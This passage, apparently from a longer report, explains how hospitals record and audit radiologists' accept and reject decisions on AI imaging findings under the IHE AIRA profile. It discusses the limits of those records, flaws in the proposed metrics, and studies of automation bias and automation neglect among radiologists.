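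Default acceptance saves a lot of work when a program is usually right, and it is reasonable when the assessor has gone through the whole scan, as IHE intends for quality assurance. It is much riskier if a hospital applies it to decisions from routine reading. Suppose a program makes 100 findings, and radiologists look at 50 of them, reject 10, and never open the other 50. Default acceptance would record 90 accepted findings and a rejection rate of 10%, although radiologists rejected 20% of the findings they looked at. If they opened fewer findings, the program would appear to improve.

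In the AIRA profile, "accepted" means that the assessor considers the finding correct. A default acceptance gets the same code as a deliberate one, and no other field distinguishes them. A hospital that wants to tell them apart has to record the difference outside the AIRA record, for example in the viewer's interaction log.

### Screenshots, PDFs and missing identifiers

Some AI programs send their results as a PDF or as a screenshot with the marks drawn on it. AIRA treats each of these files as one finding, because its parts can't be given separate statuses. If a screenshot marks five nodules and one is actually a vessel, the radiologist can only accept all five or reject all five. Either status would be wrong about some of the marks, and an analyst who saw only the status couldn't tell which ones. AIRA also treats a parametric map, an image in which each pixel holds a measured quantity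 such as blood flow, as one finding.

Structured reports can have the same problem for a less visible reason. AIRA uses each finding's unique identifier to distinguish it from the others, but DICOM does not require every AI program to supply these identifiers. If they are missing, the profile treats the whole report as a single finding, even when it contains ten nodules with separate measurements. IHE recommends that the assessment software be able to make a corrected copy with identifiers and hide the original. This lets the radiologist assess the findings separately, but it adds another version between the AI's output and the file the radiologist judged. Hospitals that plan to record adjudications should probably ask for these identifiers before they buy an AI program.

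### What the hospital has to decide

AIRA specifies a format for results but very little about how to reach them. It has no criteria for when a finding is correct, so if a program measures a nodule at 7 mm and two radiologists would both have measured it at 7.5 mm, one may accept the measurement and the other may modify it. The profile also has no procedure for checking assessments, such as review by a second reader or comparison with biopsies.

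The IHE profile also does not resolve conflicts between assessors. Two radiologists can open the same scan at the same time, each working from the AI's original report, and one may accept a nodule that the other rejects. Each assessment can refer only to files that existed when it began, so neither will mention the other. The archive could end up with two replacement reports in clinical view, one with the nodule and one without. IHE states that the profile does not specify how to handle this.

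Hospitals also have to decide who may see AI findings before a radiologist has assessed them. IHE treats this as a matter for local policy. One option it mentions is to block access for everyone outside the department that took the images, but an emergency doctor at night might reasonably want to see a box around a possible haemorrhage before a radiologist has reviewed it.

### The access log is a separate system

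AIRA does not create its own security log. IHE "strongly recommends", but does not require, combining AIRA with another profile, Audit Trail and Node Authentication (ATNA). Under ATNA, systems send a message called Record Audit Event whenever someone searches for, opens or stores patient data. The systems also check the identity of the machines they exchange data with and encrypt the connection.

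If Dr A's hospital uses both profiles, the access log will contain an event for opening the scan and further events for storing the new objects. When the software sends the rejection note, it logs an event called "Instances-deleted", because it can't detect whether the archive has deleted the original report or only hidden it. Someone who read only the access log might think that Dr A had destroyed the AI's output one minute before signing the report. To see what happened, they would need to find the hidden original and the Assessment Status Object.

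The access log covers people whom the assessment record omits, such as a colleague who opened the scan but assessed nothing. Comparing the two records depends on accurate clocks. AIRA is stricter about clocks than about the log, and requires the assessment software to synchronise its time with the hospital's other systems through another IHE profile, Consistent Time.

### What both can miss

Even with AIRA and ATNA in place, a hospital may not know which version of the AI program produced a finding. The replacement report copies the manufacturer, model and software version from the AI's original, but only if the original contains them. The Assessment Status Object also has a version field, but it is easy to misread because it refers to the assessment software, not the AI.

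Neither record shows what was on the radiologist's screen at the moment of decision, which matters for recognising automation bias. The access log may show that Dr A's workstation accessed the examination at 14:10, but not whether the AI boxes were switched on, whether the vessel was in view, or whether Dr A had formed an opinion before the boxes appeared. AIRA also has no field for whether the radiologist was using the AI as a second reader or had its marks on display from the start, which matters for the same reason.

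Time spent is missing for a similar reason. The assessment has an end time but no start time. Someone could count from when Dr A opened the scan, which is in the access log, but the result would include dictation, phone calls and everything else that happened in between. IHE's older profile for operational time stamps in radiology departments, SOLE, is also still on trial. According to the committee's 2024 notes, updating it would be a separate project, and someone would have to care enough to do it.

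Each correction in AIRA produces a new file that refers to the old one, which makes honest corrections easy to follow. This versioning offers much less protection against dishonest changes. ATNA's encryption protects files sent between systems, but AIRA does not require a digital signature or other seal that would reveal whether someone with administrator access had later edited a stored file. A hospital that expects to rely on these records in a dispute would need to add this protection itself.

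Finally, AIRA records assessments of findings that the AI or the radiologist reported. If both overlook a nodule, no entry mentions it.

### Is anyone using it?

Manufacturers test profiles at connectathons, events where they connect their products and independent monitors check the results. IHE's committee counted 13 vendors that tested AIR there between 2022 and 2025. According to IHE-Europe's *AIR_Test_Data*, a monitor checks the display part by working through a set of tests at the vendor's screen. AIR is also still being trialled. Nobody had tested its option for arranging results in a tree, and the committee warned that variation in how vendors use the profile might require a change that breaks existing products.

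AIRA is much less established. It was still a draft when IHE-Europe announced which new profiles vendors could test in Vienna in 2025. IHE-Europe then offered it as a new option for the Brussels connectathon of 23–27 March 2026. It is unclear whether any vendor tested it there and passed.

The Radiological Society of North America planned live demonstrations of AI in the reading workflow for its 2026 annual meeting. Its announcement, *Radiology Reimagined*, lists the standards behind them, including AIR and a profile for managing AI jobs, but not AIRA. In Europe, *IHE AI Profiles for Radiology and Integration into Radiology Reports* (Kämmerer, 2026) presented AIRA as one of seven profiles in a complete AI reporting workflow. It described how the profiles should fit together but did not report on a hospital that had installed them.

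Early adopters may also have to translate their files later, because AIRA's codes belong to a provisional set that IHE plans to move into the DICOM standard before it finalises the profile. Code changes shortly before publication led to major changes in the example files, according to *AIRA Candidate for Trial Implementation* (Schroeder, 2025), an email exchange among committee members. The published text still contains some inconsistencies. It assigns the code for "assessment status" to IHE's own set in one table and to DICOM's in another, so manufacturers who follow different tables could produce files that each other's software fails to read.

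A hospital that wants AIRA can ask vendors for an integration statement. IHE's *Appendix F* explains that manufacturers use this document to list the profiles that a particular version of a product supports and the roles it fills. The roles matter because an archive that supports AIRA can store assessments and hide the old results, but the radiologist still needs a viewer that fills the Quality Note Creator role to create the assessments.

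## What can the records show about how well the AI works?

Stored decisions show how often radiologists agree with an AI program and whether that rate is changing. This is different from how often the program is right, because radiologists accept some false findings, reject some true ones, and miss some abnormalities that the program also misses. To measure accuracy, a hospital has to check some scans again, and the result depends heavily on which scans it picks.

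### The rates in the AIRA profile

AIRA, the common format for storing these decisions, proposes two rates as a basis for alarms. IHE calls them the prevalence of correct results (PCR) and the prevalence of incorrect results (PIR):

PCR = accepted ÷ (accepted + modified)

PIR = (rejected + modified + added) ÷ (accepted + modified)

Despite their names, the two rates do not add up to 100%. PCR leaves out rejected findings, so it stays the same however many findings radiologists reject. PIR rises with rejections, but it can exceed 100% because rejected and added findings count in the numerator and not the denominator.

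IHE also suggests calculating positive predictive value, the share of AI findings that are true. It counts accepted and modified findings as true positives, rejected ones as false positives, and added ones as false negatives. But the formula in the specification divides the true positives by the true positives plus the false *negatives*, which gives sensitivity. The formula for negative predictive value has a similar error and gives the share of AI findings that are false.

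The table compares two invented months that differ only in the number of rejections.

| | March | April |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 70 | 70 |
| Modified | 10 | 10 |
| Rejected | 20 | 80 |
| Added | 5 | 5 |
| PCR | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| PIR | 44% | 119% |
| Positive predictive value, IHE's formula | 94% | 94% |
| Positive predictive value, usual formula | 80% | 50% |

Radiologists rejected four times as many findings in April, yet an alarm set on PCR or on IHE's version of positive predictive value would not go off. A hospital would do better to track rejections as a share of all assessed findings. It should also ask how a vendor's dashboard calculates any rate with a familiar name. AIRA is still in trial use, so IHE can correct the formulas.

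A third measure, the enhanced detection rate, concerns what the AI adds to the radiologist's own reading. IHE defines it as human findings divided by additional AI findings, so it falls as the AI contributes more. Calculating it requires knowing what the radiologist would have found alone, which an AIRA record does not contain.

IHE warns that findings marked "clinically relevant" are of limited use on their own for performance statistics, because they exclude correct findings that the radiologist had no reason to report. Excluding these lowers the AI's measured accuracy, while default acceptance raises it by counting findings as correct even if nobody opened them.

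### What an alarm can mean

Hospitals can look for unusual changes with a control chart, which plots a figure over time between an upper and a lower limit. Cook and colleagues use them at Mayo Clinic for weekly counts of AI use, with limits based on earlier years. Control charts would also work for rejection rates, but only with enough findings. If a program produces 200 findings a week and radiologists usually reject 30%, limits set at three standard deviations would be about 20% and 40%, so a lasting rise to 35% could go unnoticed for weeks.

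IHE lists several possible causes of an alarm: poor image quality, use of the program outside its intended purpose, gaps in user training or system integration, and data drift. Data drift is a change in the patients, scanners or scanning methods that makes new images differ from those the developers worked with. IHE expects assessments to show that something is wrong and where to start looking, but not to explain every problem.

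At Mayo, the explanation for failures was often in data about the images. A program that outlines arteries in the head and neck failed more and more often during 2024. The individual error reports seemed unrelated, but an annual review traced many of the failures to new CT scanners, and then to the large images and thin slices those scanners often produce. The team stopped sending such images to the program while developing a new model.

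Another Mayo program, which maps nerve fibres in the brain, stopped running because someone had changed the name of an MRI series and the routing software no longer recognised it. Neither problem would have raised the rejection rate, since radiologists have nothing to reject when a program produces no output. Hospitals therefore need to record how often each program runs as well as what radiologists decide.

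### Why acceptance is not accuracy

The acceptance rate depends on both the program and its readers. If *p* is the share of AI findings that are true, *a* the share of true findings that radiologists accept, and *b* the share of false findings that they accept, then:

acceptance rate = *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*

Suppose an AI program reports 1,000 findings, of which 700 are true. Careful radiologists accept 98% of the true findings (686) and 10% of the false ones (30), so the acceptance rate is 71.6%. A year later, the radiologists are busier or trust the program more, and they accept the same number of true findings but half of the false ones (150). The acceptance rate has risen to 83.6%, although the program has not changed.

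On a dashboard this would look like progress. In fact, the share of accepted findings that are false has risen from about 4% to 18%. A better program with careful readers could produce exactly the same acceptance rate:

| | AI findings that are true | False findings that readers accept | Acceptance rate | Accepted findings that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful readers | 70% | 10% | 71.6% | 4% |
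| Same AI, less careful readers | 70% | 50% | 83.6% | 18% |
| Better AI, careful readers | 83.6% | 10% | 83.6% | 2% |

Zentefis (2026) studied nearly 400 radiologists using software that detects pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the software's positive results at first, but only 12% by the second year. Those percentages alone don't show whether the software improved, the radiologists learned when to trust it, or they checked it less closely.

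A blind re-read could help separate these explanations. The hospital would draw a random sample of accepted findings and have an experienced radiologist read those scans without seeing the AI marks or the first radiologist's decision. Among 200 accepted findings, the reviewer should find about 8 false ones if the first row of the table is right and 36 if the second is, a large enough difference to tell the two apart. A second sample, taken from the rejected findings, would show how many true findings the readers had dismissed. With both samples the hospital could estimate *p*, *a* and *b*.

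### Abnormalities that nobody recorded

Re-reading a sample of the AI's findings still would not show how many abnormalities the program misses, because the records have no entry for those that the radiologist also missed.

Suppose a set of scans contains 100 real nodules. The program marks 80 of them, and the radiologists accept all 80 and add 12 that it missed. Nobody notices the other eight. According to the record, the program found 80 out of 92 nodules, a sensitivity of 87%, when the true figure is 80%. If the radiologists then pay less attention to unmarked areas and add only four nodules, the apparent sensitivity rises to 95%, even though the program still finds the same 80 nodules and the radiologists miss more.

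To count the missing nodules, the hospital needs information from outside the record. It can follow patients to find out who had a nodule at the time of the scan, though this takes time and misses patients who go to another hospital. It can also have someone independently review a sample of scans, including those on which the program marked nothing.

### Reviewing only the disagreements

Because independent review is expensive, a hospital may send experts only the scans on which the AI and the radiologist disagree. *Clinical utility study confirms need for strong AI oversight* (Carey, 2024) describes how Northwell, a network with 19 hospitals and 20 imaging centres in New York, did this for Aidoc's pulmonary embolism detection software. Radiologists had to fill in a field in each report stating whether the patient had an embolism. A language program checked that field against the text of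 the report, and staff resolved any discrepancies by hand. This gave Northwell an explicit answer for every scan without asking radiologists to click on AI findings.

Northwell compared these answers with the AI results for 32,501 CT scans over about 17 months. The two matched on 97.8% of the scans and differed on 708. Expert radiologists settled the differences, and the hospital amended patients' reports where necessary.

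In the published results, the experts sided with the original radiologist in 88.7% of disagreements and with the AI in 11.3%, according to Respiratory Therapy. DOTmed reports that they agreed with the radiologist in 85.6% of cases where only the AI had flagged an embolism, and in 89.8% of cases where only the radiologist had reported one. About one in seven of the AI-only flags was therefore a real embolism missing from the radiologist's report. At a conference in 2024, the group had put the AI's share of correct answers at 23%, so either the set of disagreements or some of the experts' verdicts must have changed before publication.

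These reviews found errors that mattered to patients, but they are weaker evidence of overall accuracy. The published study reported a sensitivity of 99.2% for radiologists working with the AI. If the experts reviewed only scans on which the AI and the radiologist disagreed, that figure leaves out every embolism that both missed. The conference figures imply that neither found an embolism on roughly 29,000 scans. If one in 200 of those scans did show one, there would be about 145 more missed cases, and sensitivity would be about 95%.

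The radiologists had also seen the AI results before reporting. Northwell's figures therefore cannot show how many of the agreements were independent.

### Reviewing a random sample

A British audit included scans on which the AI and the radiologist agreed. Medica, a company whose radiologists report scans remotely for hospitals, uses Qure.ai software to flag bleeding in the head. In *A retrospective audit of an artificial intelligence software*, Pettet, West and colleagues (2024) took a random sample of head CT scans from 44 UK hospitals over four months. Removing duplicates left 1,315 scans, each from a different patient. Thirty experienced radiologists shared the review. They looked at each scan first, then at the original report and the AI output, and recorded whether they agreed with the AI.

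| | Auditor saw a bleed | Auditor saw no bleed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI flagged a bleed | 96 | 69 | 165 |
| AI flagged nothing | 16 | 1,134 | 1,150 |
| Total | 112 | 1,203 | 1,315 |

The AI found 86% of the bleeds, and 58% of its flags were correct. It agreed with the auditors on 93.5% of the scans, but most of the patients had no bleed, so a program that never flagged anything would have agreed on 91.5%.

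The auditors also recorded why they thought the AI had gone wrong. Of the 69 false alarms, they attributed 21 to blur caused by patient movement, 15 to tumours that look like fresh blood, and 14 to calcium deposits. Nine of the 16 missed bleeds were in the space around the brain, and the auditors described eight of them as small or tiny. A hospital can use reasons like these to warn radiologists to be sceptical of a flag on a blurred scan. It could not get such reasons from AIRA records, which have no field for them.

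Auditors could also mark a correct flag as a "great spot" if the bleed was subtle. They did this for only two of the 96. A radiologist would therefore probably have noticed most of the bleeds that the AI found anyway, although flagging them could still have moved urgent patients up the queue.

The reference standard was not very strong. Only one auditor reviewed each scan, and the auditors saw the AI output before giving a rating, which may have influenced them. Four of the paper's seven authors worked for Qure.ai. The 1,315 scans included too few bleeds to estimate precisely what share the AI found, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 78% to 92%.

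Pettet and colleagues also did not analyse the discrepancies that auditors raised whenever they disagreed with the original report. Doing so would have shown how often the reporting radiologists had agreed with one of the AI's 69 false alarms, and how many of the AI's 16 missed bleeds they had missed too.

### When clinicians choose what to rate

Many hospitals may have only the ratings that busy clinicians choose to give, since they will have neither a random sample nor a required answer for every scan. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues, 2026) reports such ratings from the Montreal Heart Institute. PACS-AI is open-source software that runs AI programs inside a hospital and displays their results in a viewer. Clinicians can rate any result, and a negative rating opens a short questionnaire asking why.

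Over 13 weeks ending in August 2026, clinicians gave 638 ratings, covering 14.9% of the AI reports, and 498 of the ratings (78.1%) were positive. At that coverage, there were about 4,280 reports in all, of which about 3,640 had no rating. The approval rate for all reports would be 97% if clinicians would have approved of every unrated report, and 12% if they would have disapproved of every one. Neither extreme is plausible, but the ratings alone cannot narrow the range.

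Kadoury and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians review flagged and discordant cases more often than cases where everyone agrees, so agreement rates are biased estimates of accuracy. The ratings also came from a small group, since the installation has 25 users.

The reasons for the 140 negative ratings are more informative than the approval rate. Clinicians said the AI had missed something clinically relevant in 41 cases and disagreed with a measurement in 33. In another 19, the program had used the wrong series of images or the wrong side of the body. But 24 complaints were about unclear or wordy text and 14 were about slow results, so an AI report can get a negative rating even when its findings are correct.

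PACS-AI also logs which version of a program produced each result and gives a reason when a program does not run. During about six weeks in summer 2026, 92 of 607 attempts to run its heart programs failed, all because the examination lacked the type of images the program needed.

### Using the signed report

Comparing AI results with signed reports avoids most of the problems of voluntary feedback, because every scan gets a report. Of the 16 radiologists Chow and colleagues interviewed, some made this comparison by hand, but ten were not monitoring AI at all.

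The American College of Radiology (ACR) automates this comparison in its Assess-AI registry. Each hospital submits the AI result, the text of the final report, and technical data about the scan, with identifying details removed. According to ACR's *Assess-AI FAQs*, the registry uses a language model to determine from the report whether the radiologist reported a finding such as bleeding in the head. ACR calls the model's output "surrogate ground truth" and acknowledges that language models can make mistakes.

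ACR's *Assess-AI Ingest Specification* (2024) requires every AI result to include the software version, so a hospital can see whether radiologists agreed with the AI more or less often after an update. ACR's *Assess-AI Report User Guide* (2025) describes a dashboard, updated monthly, that compares each hospital's rate of agreement with the national rate for the same program and task. If disagreements increase, staff can trace the individual cases inside the hospital's network.

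By 2026 the registry covered at least twelve tasks, from detecting collapsed lungs to estimating bone age, according to the American College of Radiology. It launched in late 2024 and seems to have started small. Radiology Business' *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI* later reported that four health systems were fully live and dozens more were joining.

Comparing a hospital's rate with the national rate can reveal a local problem, such as a scanner whose images the program misreads. But the dashboard's 95% confidence interval is for the national rate, and hospitals should not treat it as the normal range for a single site. The interval narrows as the registry collects more scans, while a small hospital's own rate will still vary a good deal by chance. A hospital outside the interval may have a different mix of patients or have had an unusual month.

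The registry also cannot detect a habit that radiologists everywhere share. If they all start to follow the AI more readily, the agreement rate will rise at every site and nationally.

Hall (2026) interviewed Nina Kottler, the chief medical AI officer of Mosaic Clinical Technologies, for *Emerging Insights on Generative AI in Radiology, Clinical Governance and Post-Deployment Monitoring*. Kottler explains that comparing reports with AI results gives only rates of agreement and disagreement. She proposes that radiologists then review some cases of each kind and extrapolate to the rest.

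This design is sound because it includes cases where the AI and the radiologist agreed, which Northwell's experts seem not to have reviewed, but it needs large samples. If reviewers checked 600 scans that both the AI and the radiologist had called negative and found no missed embolism, the true rate of missed embolisms could still be as high as about one in 200. At Northwell, that rate would again come to 145 patients.

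### Who reads the rejections?

Carey (2026), in *ECR*, reports that at the European Congress of Radiology in March 2026, the consultant Sergey Morozov described a pilot project to add a feedback function to PACS. The project, led by the radiologist Peter Mildenberger, would let radiologists reject AI results that are clearly wrong. Morozov stressed that somebody has to check the rejected results, and argued for a committee with the power to retrain staff, approach a vendor or withdraw a program.

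The radiologist Hugh Harvey thought vendors should let radiologists send feedback on individual cases from within their normal workflow, because few busy people will search the documentation for an email address. Harvey estimated that radiologists who use AI see discrepancies in perhaps 5% to 10% of cases, many of them harmless. Very few of these discrepancies appear in published safety data, so the data may make the software look safer than it is.

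Some in the audience worried that a hospital could use a recorded disagreement against the radiologist. If this worry leads radiologists to reject a finding in their report without pressing the button, the assessment record will show fewer disagreements than there were. Comparing the record with the signed reports could reveal the missing disagreements.

### Many dissenters or one

Harvey's rule of thumb for reading the log is that if every radiologist in a department keeps disagreeing with the AI, the AI probably has a problem, but if only one does, the problem may be with that radiologist. This is a reasonable way to decide where to look first, but either conclusion can be wrong.

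Radiologists can dislike a program even when it works as its manufacturer promised. *Implementing an AI algorithm in the clinical setting* describes software for detecting blocked brain arteries that one hospital ran in its emergency department for most of September 2021. Radiologists received it poorly. According to the paper, they probably misjudged its accuracy because few of the patients had a blocked artery, so even a good program would produce many false alarms. The paper recommends telling radiologists in advance what share of alarms will be false at their hospital. The hospital might still decide that so many false alarms are not worth the trouble, but asking the vendor to repair the software would not help.

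The second half of the rule is riskier, because the radiologist who differs from the rest may be the best reader in the department. In the earlier example, careful radiologists accepted 71.6% of AI findings and less careful ones accepted 83.6%. If one careful radiologist works with nine less careful colleagues, that radiologist will be the outlier, and telling them to act more like the others would make patients less safe.

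A radiologist can also become an outlier without changing how often they reject AI results. In the study by Zentefis, a radiologist who rejected 30% of the positive AI results would have been typical at the start but stood out by the second year.

Acceptance rates also vary with the scans a radiologist reads and by chance. A radiologist who reads mostly scans of patients recovering from brain surgery may see more false alarms than a colleague who reads routine emergency scans. With 50 findings, a careful reader's acceptance rate would usually fall between about 59% and 84%, so the hospital could not reliably tell that reader from less careful ones. If the hospital flags anyone whose rate falls outside a 95% range, it has about a 64% chance of flagging at least one radiologist in a department of 20 who are all equally good.

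Many hospitals already have the data to compare radiologists' decisions on AI findings. The Assess-AI specification, for instance, includes the reporting physician, under a code that only the submitting hospital can link to a name. Before questioning a radiologist whose decisions stand out, a department should compare them with those of colleagues who read similar scans, then have someone re-read a sample of the disputed findings blind.

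The re-read is necessary because two radiologists can have the same acceptance rate even if one is much better at telling true findings from false ones. For example, if one accepts 98% of true findings and 10% of false ones, and the other accepts 81% of true findings and 50% of false ones, both accept about 72% of AI findings from the program in the earlier example. A reviewer who re-read 40 rejected findings from each would expect to find about two real abnormalities among the first radiologist's and about 19 among the second's.

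## Do radiologists defer to AI findings when they read?

In experiments, wrong AI output makes many radiologists, including experienced ones, less accurate. But radiologists can also give accurate AI output too little weight, sometimes in the same experiment. Evidence from everyday practice is harder to interpret, because hospitals can count how often radiologists agree with a program but rarely know what those radiologists would have reported without it.

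### Experiments with wrong AI advice

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with what they believed was an AI system. The system suggested a BI-RADS category, a standard grade of how suspicious the image looks, for each mammogram. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the other 40, 12 were deliberately wrong.

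| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

The gap between 80% and 20% probably overstates the harm from wrong advice. The radiologists had a suggestion for every mammogram, and the correct ones presumably helped them, so the gap also includes the benefit of good advice. If inexperienced radiologists would have rated 60% of mammograms correctly on their own, for instance, bad advice would account for 40 of the 60 points.

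Inexperienced radiologists were more likely than experienced ones to follow an AI suggestion that was too high (a false alarm). But when the suggestion was too low, experts were as likely to follow it as everyone else, according to *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology*.

Newer experiments compare readings of the same images with and without AI. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in the brain's arteries, on 20 MRI scans. On some scans, the AI had marked a harmless feature. Inexperienced readers rated these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the marks and in 7 with them. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. With so few readers at each level, the differences between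 the groups are only suggestive.

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, studied cancers that the AI fails to mark. Ten readers from Britain's national breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI and again six weeks later with a commercial AI program. The set included 14 cancers that the program had missed. The median reader detected 71% of these (about ten) without the program and 39% (five or six) with it. Eye tracking also showed that readers' eyes paused slightly less often on these images, 0.44 times a second compared with 0.47.

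The readers did better with AI on 14 mammograms of healthy women that the program had wrongly flagged, clearing 39% of them, compared with 21% without it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* includes an example with three AI prompts, with suspicion scores of 35%, 35% and 10%. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on this mammogram without AI, but only two did with it. The low scores may have reassured them.

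A change in the readers' caution could explain part of both results. Everyone read without AI first, so if they had become more reluctant to recall women by the second round, they would have missed more cancers and cleared more healthy women. General reluctance should also have lowered detection of the cancers that the program had marked correctly, so checking that detection rate would help to test this explanation. Hall (2026) notes in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that the readers also had little previous experience of using AI. Their habits might change with practice.

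*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, another 2026 experiment, found a similar imbalance between missed cancers and false alarms. Many European screening programmes have two people read each mammogram, and the experiment compared what second readers did after a radiologist's reading with what they did after an AI's.

| First reader | Sensitivity, first reader alone | Sensitivity, after second reader | Specificity, first reader alone | Specificity, after second reader |
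|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | 84.3% | 90.7% | 84.5% | 83.6% |
| AI | 83.6% | 85.2% | 71.5% | 79.5% |

Second readers corrected many of the AI's false alarms but found few of the cancers it had missed. They found considerably more of the missed cancers when the first reader was a radiologist.

### Three readers and their eyes

Averages can hide large differences between radiologists. Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2025), in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, recorded where three radiologists looked while reading 180 chest X-rays, 120 of which showed a nodule or mass. Each radiologist read the X-rays first with boxes marking supposed AI findings, then without the boxes at least two weeks later. The researchers had prepared the boxes but told the radiologists that they came from an AI with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity.

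When a box correctly marked a nodule, the radiologists looked at it 1.3 seconds sooner on average. They spent 4.9 seconds longer on the image in total and looked at more of the lungs, so the boxes evidently did not make them stop searching once they had found the nodule. Mammography may be different. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) describes a 2025 experiment with 12 radiologists and 150 mammograms in which reading time hardly changed. Matsumoto and colleagues report that those readers looked at less of the breast when they had AI, although their accuracy improved.

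The three chest radiologists responded very differently to wrong boxes. The table gives their correct readings without boxes, then with them.

| | Reader 1 | Reader 2 | Reader 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 X-rays with a nodule but no box | 7, then 8 | 8, then 2 | 5, then 7 |
| 12 X-rays with no nodule but a wrong box | 12, then 11 | 7, then 2 | 12, then 10 |
| All 180 X-rays | 77%, then 79% | 74%, then 81% | 72%, then 82% |

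Reader 2 agreed with the boxes on 95% of the X-rays. This reader typically spent about five seconds on an image with a correct box, while the other two spent 13 to 15 seconds. Yet Reader 2's overall accuracy rose from 74% to 81%, close to the accuracy of the boxes. A department that looked only at overall accuracy would correctly conclude that the AI had helped this reader on average, but it would miss that the reader had nearly stopped giving an independent second opinion.

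### Giving the AI too little weight

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found automation neglect in a much larger experiment. They recruited 227 radiologists, mostly through companies that read scans remotely for hospitals, and used chest X-rays from 324 patients. The radiologists read X-rays in four ways: with the image alone, with AI output, with the patient's clinical history, and with both. The AI gave the probability of each medical condition as a percentage but did not mark locations on the image. The radiologists also gave a probability, and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. The reference standard was the combined opinion of five chest specialists.

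The AI, a model from 2019, was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When radiologists saw its output, their estimates were on average 18% closer to the AI's, but their average accuracy did not improve. Their accuracy rose when the AI gave a condition a very low probability and fell when the probability was in the middle of the range. Clinical history, which the AI did not use, reduced the radiologists' error by 4%.

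To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues used a model of how people combine two pieces of evidence:

log(final odds) = *b* × log(strength of the AI evidence) + *d* × log(radiologist's own odds)

The odds are the probability that the condition is present divided by the probability that it is absent. The strength of the AI evidence is how many times more likely the AI's output is if the condition is present than if it is absent. For an ideal reader, *b* and *d* both equal 1. The paper calls it automation bias when *b* is greater than *d*, and automation neglect when *b* is less than *d*. These radiologists had a *d* close to 1 and a lower *b*, so they gave the AI too little weight compared with their own judgement.

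The radiologists also made a mistake that the paper calls signal dependence neglect. They treated all of the AI's evidence as new, even though it came from the same X-ray they had read and they had already considered part of it.

An invented example shows how the two mistakes interact. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and estimates the probability of pneumonia at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. The AI's output is six times as likely in patients with pneumonia as in those without. But the AI is responding mostly to the same shadow, so its output should multiply the radiologist's odds by only 1.5, which gives a probability of 27%. A radiologist who ignored the overlap would multiply the odds by six and arrive at 60%. One who also gave the AI half its proper weight (*b* = 0.5) would arrive at 38%. This radiologist shows automation neglect by the paper's definition, but the final estimate is too close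 to the AI's.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, most cases should go either to a radiologist without AI or to the AI alone. This conclusion may not apply to programs that mark a location, because a radiologist can check a box against the image but has little way of checking a bare percentage.

Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, analysed data from 140 radiologists in the same experiment to find out who benefits from AI. On a 100-point scale, the AI reduced one radiologist's average error by 1.4 points and increased another's by 1.3. Years of experience, specialising in chest imaging and familiarity with AI tools did not predict who would benefit. Dratsch and colleagues did find that experience mattered, but they measured responses to wrong advice, whereas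 Yu and colleagues measured the overall effect of mostly reasonable advice.

The size of the AI's error mattered more. When its probability was within 20 points of the reference standard, it reduced radiologists' error by an average of 0.7 points. When it was off by more than 80 points, which was rare, it increased their error by 17 points.

Yu and colleagues also show how comparing radiologists before and after installing AI can mislead a department. When they used the same cases to identify weak readers and to measure improvement, the weak readers seemed to benefit most. With separate cases, the pattern was no longer statistically significant. Some readers had looked weak only because they were unlucky on certain cases, and on average their luck was better the next time.

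### Pulmonary embolism in live practice

The fall in rejections from 30% to 12% mentioned earlier comes from *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026). The study covers 117,063 CT scans for suspected pulmonary embolism, which 389 radiologists read at eight sites of a US hospital system between 2012 and 2024. The sites introduced AI between 2019 and 2022, so these totals include earlier scans read without it. The figures on agreement come from 53,880 scans with an AI result, read by 169 radiologists.

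The researchers combined data from several places:

| Information | Source |
|---|---|
| Whether the AI flagged an embolism | AI vendor's log |
| Whether the radiologist hovered over the alert, and when they opened the scan and signed the report | AI vendor's log |
| Whether the radiologist diagnosed an embolism | Text of the report, extracted by software |
| Later scans and deaths | Hospital's health records |
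| Radiologist's gender and experience | National registries |

None of these sources contains an explicit decision to accept or reject the AI finding. The researchers counted a rejection whenever the vendor's log had a flag and the report had no embolism, so their figures include passive rejections.

The alert was bright orange and included a preview of the suspicious image, and the software moved the scan to the top of the queue. But for the typical radiologist, 99.7% of the scans were already open when the alert arrived, so radiologists may often have started to form an opinion before they saw the AI result. The study has no record of whether they had.

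The average radiologist agreed with the AI in 84% of cases when it flagged an embolism and in 97% when it did not. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues conclude that radiologists accept the AI's negative results more readily than its positive ones. But embolism is uncommon, which alone would produce a similar gap even if radiologists never saw the AI results.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have an embolism, and the AI flags 90 of them along with 18 patients who do not have one. Radiologists reading without AI find 95% of the embolisms and wrongly report one in 1% of the other patients. Their readings would match about 86 of the 108 flags, or 79%, and about 874 of the 892 negative results, or 98%. This gap is larger than the one in the study, even though these radiologists never saw the AI results and so could not have trusted or distrusted them.

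Only the AI reported an embolism on 1.7% of all the scans, and only the radiologist did on 1.6%. Radiologists therefore disagreed with the AI about equally often in each direction.

### Learning or growing deference?

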